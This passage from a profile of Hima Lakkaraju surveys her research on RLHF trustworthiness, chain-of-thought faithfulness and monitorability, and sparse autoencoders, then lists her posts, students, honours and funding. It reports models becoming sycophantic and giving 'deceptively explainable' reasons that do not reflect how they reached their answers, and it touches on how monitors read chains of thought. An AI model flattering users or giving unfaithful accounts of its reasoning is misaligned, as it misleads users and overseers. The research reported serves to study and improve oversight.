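Such attacks bypass refusals that come largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more trustworthy in other ways. They trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected ones.

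| Aspect | What the test measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising that an action is wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Producing offensive text | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes about groups | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | 12% worse |

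The imitation step caused most of the increase in bias and the decline in truthfulness, and the comparisons caused most of the decline in privacy. Li and colleagues suggested that the training made the models more likely to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy.

That might explain the good result as well as the bad ones. In the bias test, the models had to say whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, and "yes" was always the biased answer. In the ethics test, they had to say whether 983 actions were immoral, and "yes" was always correct. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore look both more ethical and more biased. An ethics test that included both right and wrong actions could have distinguished better moral judgment from a tendency to say yes.

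These results date from an early period of language models. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but did not test any, and some leading developers were already adding data with safety labels to their training. The warning that users' general approval is a poor substitute for testing each aspect separately has lasted better.

### Chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reads like an explanation, so it again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the model reached its answer this way.

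Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, approached this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changed. In one of their tests, early answering, researchers cut the chain short and make the model answer from what remains. Suppose the model is asked for 5!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. If it answers 120 only after the multiplication is written out, it probably used the written steps. If it answers 120 with no steps at all, the chain may not have contributed to the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks they studied.

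Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve matters. Working with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model, they explored three approaches:

- They put examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt. This usually raised faithfulness but often lowered accuracy.
- They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 further on such examples. In one version, GPT-3.5's faithfulness score on logic questions rose from 0.40 to 0.51, while its accuracy slipped from 0.47 to 0.43. On algebra problems, faithfulness did not improve at all.
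- They looked for signals inside Llama 3 that went with faithful reasoning and strengthened them. This made no significant difference, and the best settings varied from one set of questions to another.

The early answering test limits all these results because it measures only whether the model needed its chain of thought, which is one part of whether the chain is a true account of its reasoning. GPT-4 could answer many of the questions without a chain, so it scored as unfaithful by definition. But a person who knows that 5! is 120 can still explain honestly why it is.

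Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva have since questioned such measures directly in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, a paper cited in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026). The underlying problem also remains, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows.

### From faithfulness to monitoring

More recently, Lakkaraju has studied the more practical question of whether someone reading a chain of thought can tell what influenced the answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied how this changes as models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Earlier researchers had noticed that chains often become easier to monitor early in such training, even though the model isn't rewarded for it.

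The team measured this by adding hints to questions and using a second language model to check the chains for signs of the hints' influence. The score is the share of influenced answers that this monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and leaves 90% of uninfluenced ones unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores zero.

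They found that the improvement depends heavily on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.17 with exercises in following detailed instructions, but by only 0.06 with science questions. Later gains were smaller, and the score fell with mathematics. Adding a final stage of instruction exercises raised one model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64, though that model also had more training in total. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor, and chains for harder problems were harder to monitor.

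The models' written reasoning became more useful to a monitor because the models attended more to the prompt and their responses became more predictable. Their answers did not come to depend more on that reasoning, so a chain of thought can become easier to monitor without becoming a better account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title. Xiong and colleagues used two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

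Another way to check a model is to look inside it. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for a concept a person can name, but many respond to trivial things, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, blamed this on treating each token separately. A passage about plant biology stays on that subject for many words, while its grammar changes from word to word. They therefore set aside a fifth of the features for meaning and trained them to stay similar between neighbouring tokens but differ between unrelated texts, leaving the other features to capture the rest. Lakkaraju had used much the same fact about language in 2011, when her review models assumed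 that a customer writes about one facet of a camera for a while.

The team tested the features on a text that joined a passage from Newton, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita. The new features changed clearly at the boundaries, while those of an existing method fluctuated from token to token. The new features also predicted a text's subject better, with little or no loss of information about grammar. Such tests show that a feature carries information about the subject, but not that the model uses that information to choose its next word.

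### The right to an explanation

In her interview with AI2050, Lakkaraju said that regulation motivates her work, citing the European Union's data protection law and AI Act and the American blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She reads all three as supporting, in some form, a person's right to know why an automated system made a decision about them. But researchers do not yet have the tools to fulfill that right, and she wants to narrow that gap through technical work.

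Lakkaraju called language models "deceptively explainable" because they always give a reason when asked. Doctors find these reasons convincing and say they would have used the same factors. Yet when researchers change those factors, the model's output may stay the same. A hospital could give a patient such an explanation and appear to have met its obligations, even though the patient learned nothing about the decision.

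Lakkaraju thinks training on human preferences is partly to blame, because it rewards a model for keeping people engaged and not for telling the truth. Truthfulness fell in her RLHF study, which offers some support for this view, but the study did not measure engagement.

She would like policymakers and the researchers who audit models to work out together which explanations are feasible. She also wants academics to have more reason to take part. She said another machine learning paper would currently do more for her career than a meeting with policymakers, even one that led to a change in the rules.

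## What posts does she hold, whom does she work with, and how has she been recognised?

Lakkaraju was an assistant professor, a rank without tenure, when she made that remark about papers and policymakers, so what counts for an academic career had practical consequences for her. She came to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018 and became an assistant professor in January 2020. She belongs to the Business School's Technology and Operations Management unit, where her colleagues study subjects such as hospital services, online shopping and battery storage.

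Her position in computer science is less clear. Lakkaraju lists appointments in both the Business School and the Department of Computer Science in her CV. The engineering school's directory entry, Harvard SEAS's *Hima Lakkaraju*, describes her as an assistant professor at the Business School and an "affiliate" in computer science. These may refer to the same arrangement. She teaches in the department and supervises some of its doctoral students.

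She is also a senior staff research scientist at Google, according to the speaker's biography for *On the Statistical Foundations of Auditing and Accountability in Modern ML Systems*, a talk she gave at Northeastern University's Network Science Institute in February 2026. Her November 2025 CV doesn't list the Google post, so she may have started between those dates, but neither document gives a start date. The biography and a 2026 version of the engineering school's directory both list her as an assistant professor at Harvard, so her rank does not seem to have changed by then.

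### The AI4LIFE group

At Harvard she leads AI4LIFE, a research group on trustworthy machine learning. On her homepage, Lakkaraju sets out four questions behind her research:

- How can researchers build models that are both interpretable and accurate enough to help people make decisions?
- How can they find and correct bias in human decisions as well as in models?
- How can they protect models and explanations from attack?
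- How can they train and test models when some outcomes are missing?

The question about missing outcomes goes back to her bail research. In the 2026 talk, Lakkaraju described a newer aim of finding out which stage of a language model's training caused a failure. Repeating the training with one stage left out would be expensive, so she and her co-authors estimate how the model would have behaved without that stage and calculate how far off the estimate could be.

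In November 2025 Lakkaraju had 11 advisees: three postdocs, seven doctoral students and a master's student. Four of the doctoral students were in Harvard's computer science department, two were at the Business School and one was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

Some of her researchers have also worked with other faculty. Lakkaraju and Marinka Zitnik both hosted Chirag Agarwal, a co-author of the erase-and-check paper, as a Harvard postdoc (Agarwal, 2025, *Chirag Agarwal CV*). Satyapriya Krishna, joint first author of the disagreement study, wrote a doctoral thesis on explanations under Lakkaraju and Finale Doshi-Velez, another Harvard computer scientist, according to Krishna's website.

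Of the 23 former advisees and interns in Lakkaraju's CV, 14 went on to universities and nine to companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Palantir. Four of them show how far their work has spread:

- Jiaqi Ma was a postdoc at Harvard in 2022–23 before becoming an assistant professor at Illinois, a move that the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced in *Ma to join iSchool faculty* (2022). He studies data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model. Developers could use such estimates to decide which data to remove or whom to pay for it. In *Ma receives NSF CAREER award* (2026), the school reported that he had won $660,307 for this research.
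- Agarwal became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in 2024 and leads the Aikyam Lab, which also works on trustworthy AI. Its website carries the line "An unexplainable system is an unauditable system".
- Suraj Srinivas, a postdoc from January 2022 to August 2024, moved to Bosch, where Srinivas works on computer vision for self-driving vehicles.
- Krishna joined Amazon. The publication list *Satyapriya Krishna* includes a July 2025 paper that evaluates the critical risks of Nova Premier, one of Amazon's own models.

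### Collaborators since 2018

Several of Lakkaraju's regular co-authors at Harvard and elsewhere brought expertise that she did not have from her doctorate. Sameer Singh, of the University of California, Irvine, had helped invent the explanation method LIME. He and Lakkaraju worked with his student Dylan Slack to show how a developer could fool it. The three also developed explanations that include a measure of their own uncertainty, and Singh and Lakkaraju shared senior authorship of the TalkToModel paper.

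Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, works on ways to guarantee that programs and models behave as intended. He and Lakkaraju studied how explanations can lead users to trust a biased model. In another paper from the same year, they looked for explanations that stay accurate when the data change.

Zitnik works on machine learning for science and medicine, especially with data that form a network, as LOGML's *Marinka Zitnik* describes. A molecule is one such network of atoms joined by bonds. An explanation of a prediction about a molecule has to identify the atoms and bonds that mattered, which is a different task from ranking factors such as income and credit history. Zitnik, Agarwal and Lakkaraju wrote several papers on how to produce and test such explanations.

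Seth Neel, a colleague in her Business School unit, works on privacy. Harvard Business School's *Awards & Honors* lists him as a winner in the first phase of a 2022 American competition for privacy technology. He and Lakkaraju studied recourse, advice to a rejected applicant on what to change to get a different decision. For example, a bank might tell someone that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough. Such advice reveals something about the model, and an attacker may be able to use it to work out whose records the bank trained the model on.

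Flavio Calmon, also at Harvard, specialises in information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey. He worked on the temporal sparse autoencoders with Lakkaraju and her students Usha Bhalla and Alex Oesterling. The four of them and Srinivas had earlier found a way to rewrite a model's internal description of a picture as a short combination of concepts that people can name.

She has also worked with researchers who study organisations. She wrote one working paper with the Business School economist Chiara Farronato on how explanations affect experts' use of AI and the accuracy of their decisions, a question her earlier user studies had left open.

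### Teaching

Lakkaraju began teaching a course on explainable AI in the computer science department in 2019, while she was a postdoc. In her CV she calls it the first full course on the subject anywhere. She has also taught introductory data science and machine learning at the Business School since 2020, so her students include future managers as well as engineers.

In 2022 she gave a short course on explainable machine learning for the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and the recordings have had more than 90,000 views on YouTube. She has also taught criticisms of explanation methods, including in a 2021 conference tutorial subtitled "When Not to Trust Your Explanations".

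Undergraduates have also contributed to her research. Emily Jia co-authored the paper on fooling LIME and SHAP, and Alexis Ross was first author of a paper on recourse, written with Lakkaraju and Bastani. Harvard gave Lakkaraju a Hoopes Prize in 2020 for supervising undergraduate theses.

### Bringing researchers and regulators together

In 2020 Lakkaraju co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative to make it easier for newcomers to enter the field. It collects learning resources, promotes the work of researchers from underrepresented groups and connects researchers with people who use machine learning at work. She later co-founded a companion initiative on "regulatable" machine learning, meaning models that can meet legal requirements.

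The companion initiative grew out of a problem that Lakkaraju, Krishna and Ma studied in a 2023 paper. People's right under European law to have their data deleted can conflict with the right to an explanation. Suppose a bank explains to an applicant that paying off one credit card would secure a loan. If other customers then have their records deleted and the bank retrains its model without those records, the new model may still refuse the loan after the applicant pays off the card.

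Lakkaraju, Ma, Agarwal and Sarah Tan organised a workshop on such conflicts at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They first held it in 2023, with six student organisers, according to the conference's page for *Regulatable ML*. The programme of the second, Regulatable ML (2024), included Yoshua Bengio on regulating the most advanced models and a panel with government officials from Singapore and Canada. One research talk presented a way to automate checks against the EU's AI Act. The workshop ran again in December 2025, when a scientist from the American standards agency NIST spoke on privacy, the subject of Howarth (2025), *Observations at the Intersection of Privacy and Machine Learning*.

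The 2024 workshop also had a session on a proposal for AI policy that Lakkaraju had signed with 16 other researchers. An expanded version, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, appeared in *Science* in July 2025 with 20 authors, including the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should shape policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

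Bommasani and colleagues see expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for governments to speed up research on it. They also want policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what is still unknown. In Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, they acknowledge that this will be hard because the field is so divided.

One worry is that a government could wait for evidence forever. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which cites the original proposal, warns that calls for more evidence have often delayed regulation, as they did with tobacco. Like that proposal, it still recommends early rules that make companies disclose information and help researchers study the risks. These rules only partly settle the harder disagreement over what to do about a danger that might cause great damage before the evidence is in.

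Lakkaraju reports in her CV that she was chosen in 2022 for the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, but could not serve because of her citizenship status.

### What her main honours reward

*MIT Technology Review* named Lakkaraju one of its 35 innovators under 35 in 2019, crediting her with designing an AI program that acts as a check on bias for judges and doctors. Her doctoral research was a series of separate methods rather than a single program, and no court had used her bail algorithm. But schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, the magazine's other example, were using her work to identify pupils who might need tutoring or mentoring.

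Her later honours mostly support future research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic computer science research, gives CAREER awards to early-career faculty who could become role models in research and teaching. Lakkaraju's 2023 award is worth $550,664 over five years.

The AI2050 fellowship supports Lakkaraju's work on evaluating the explanations that language models give and finding ways to make those explanations reliable enough to meet regulatory standards. Schmidt Sciences' *Hima Lakkaraju* dates the fellowship to 2023, while her CV gives 2024. This is probably because the funder counts from her selection and she counts from the start of the funding, which runs from 2024 to 2027. Her CV lists the amount as "US$300,00", presumably a misprint for $300,000.

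In 2025, she won a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Sloan Foundation gives to early-career scientists it considers especially promising. Fellows receive $75,000, which they can spend on any research.

### Company money and advisory work

Technology companies and banks have also paid for her research. Her CV includes these grants:

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, research award | $600,000 | 2020–2024 |
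| JP Morgan | $110,000 | 2022–2024 |
| Bayer | $100,000 | 2020–2021 |
| Amazon | $70,000 | 2021–2024 |
| Adobe | $50,000 | 2023–2024 |
| Microsoft, for computing | $22,224 | 2023–2024 |
| Google, AI for Social Good | $10,000 | 2021–2022 |
| OpenAI, for computing | $10,000 | 2024–2025 |

These add up to about $972,000, nearly two-thirds of it from Google. Some of the money may have gone to other researchers, because she was not the sole investigator on every grant. She was also a co-investigator on a $375,000 fairness project funded jointly by Amazon and the NSF. For comparison, her two grants from the NSF alone come to about $1 million, and Harvard's D^3 Institute gave her $600,000. The institute has since published a summary of the *Science* article for business readers.

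Some of these funders have a direct interest in her subjects. JP Morgan's award was for research on the privacy risks of recourse, which matter to any bank that explains why it refuses applicants. OpenAI makes two of the models whose chains of thought her group found hard to make faithful, and it featured the paper reporting this in its o1 system card.

From June 2021 to November 2022 she was also chief AI research fellow and adviser at Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models. During that time she wrote a paper with Krishnaram Kenthapadi on how people monitor models in practice. Kenthapadi's work at Fiddler included its technical strategy, according to Stanford Computer Science's *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*. Since 2020 she has been on the advisory board of a Stanford project on computational antitrust, the use of computing to enforce competition law.
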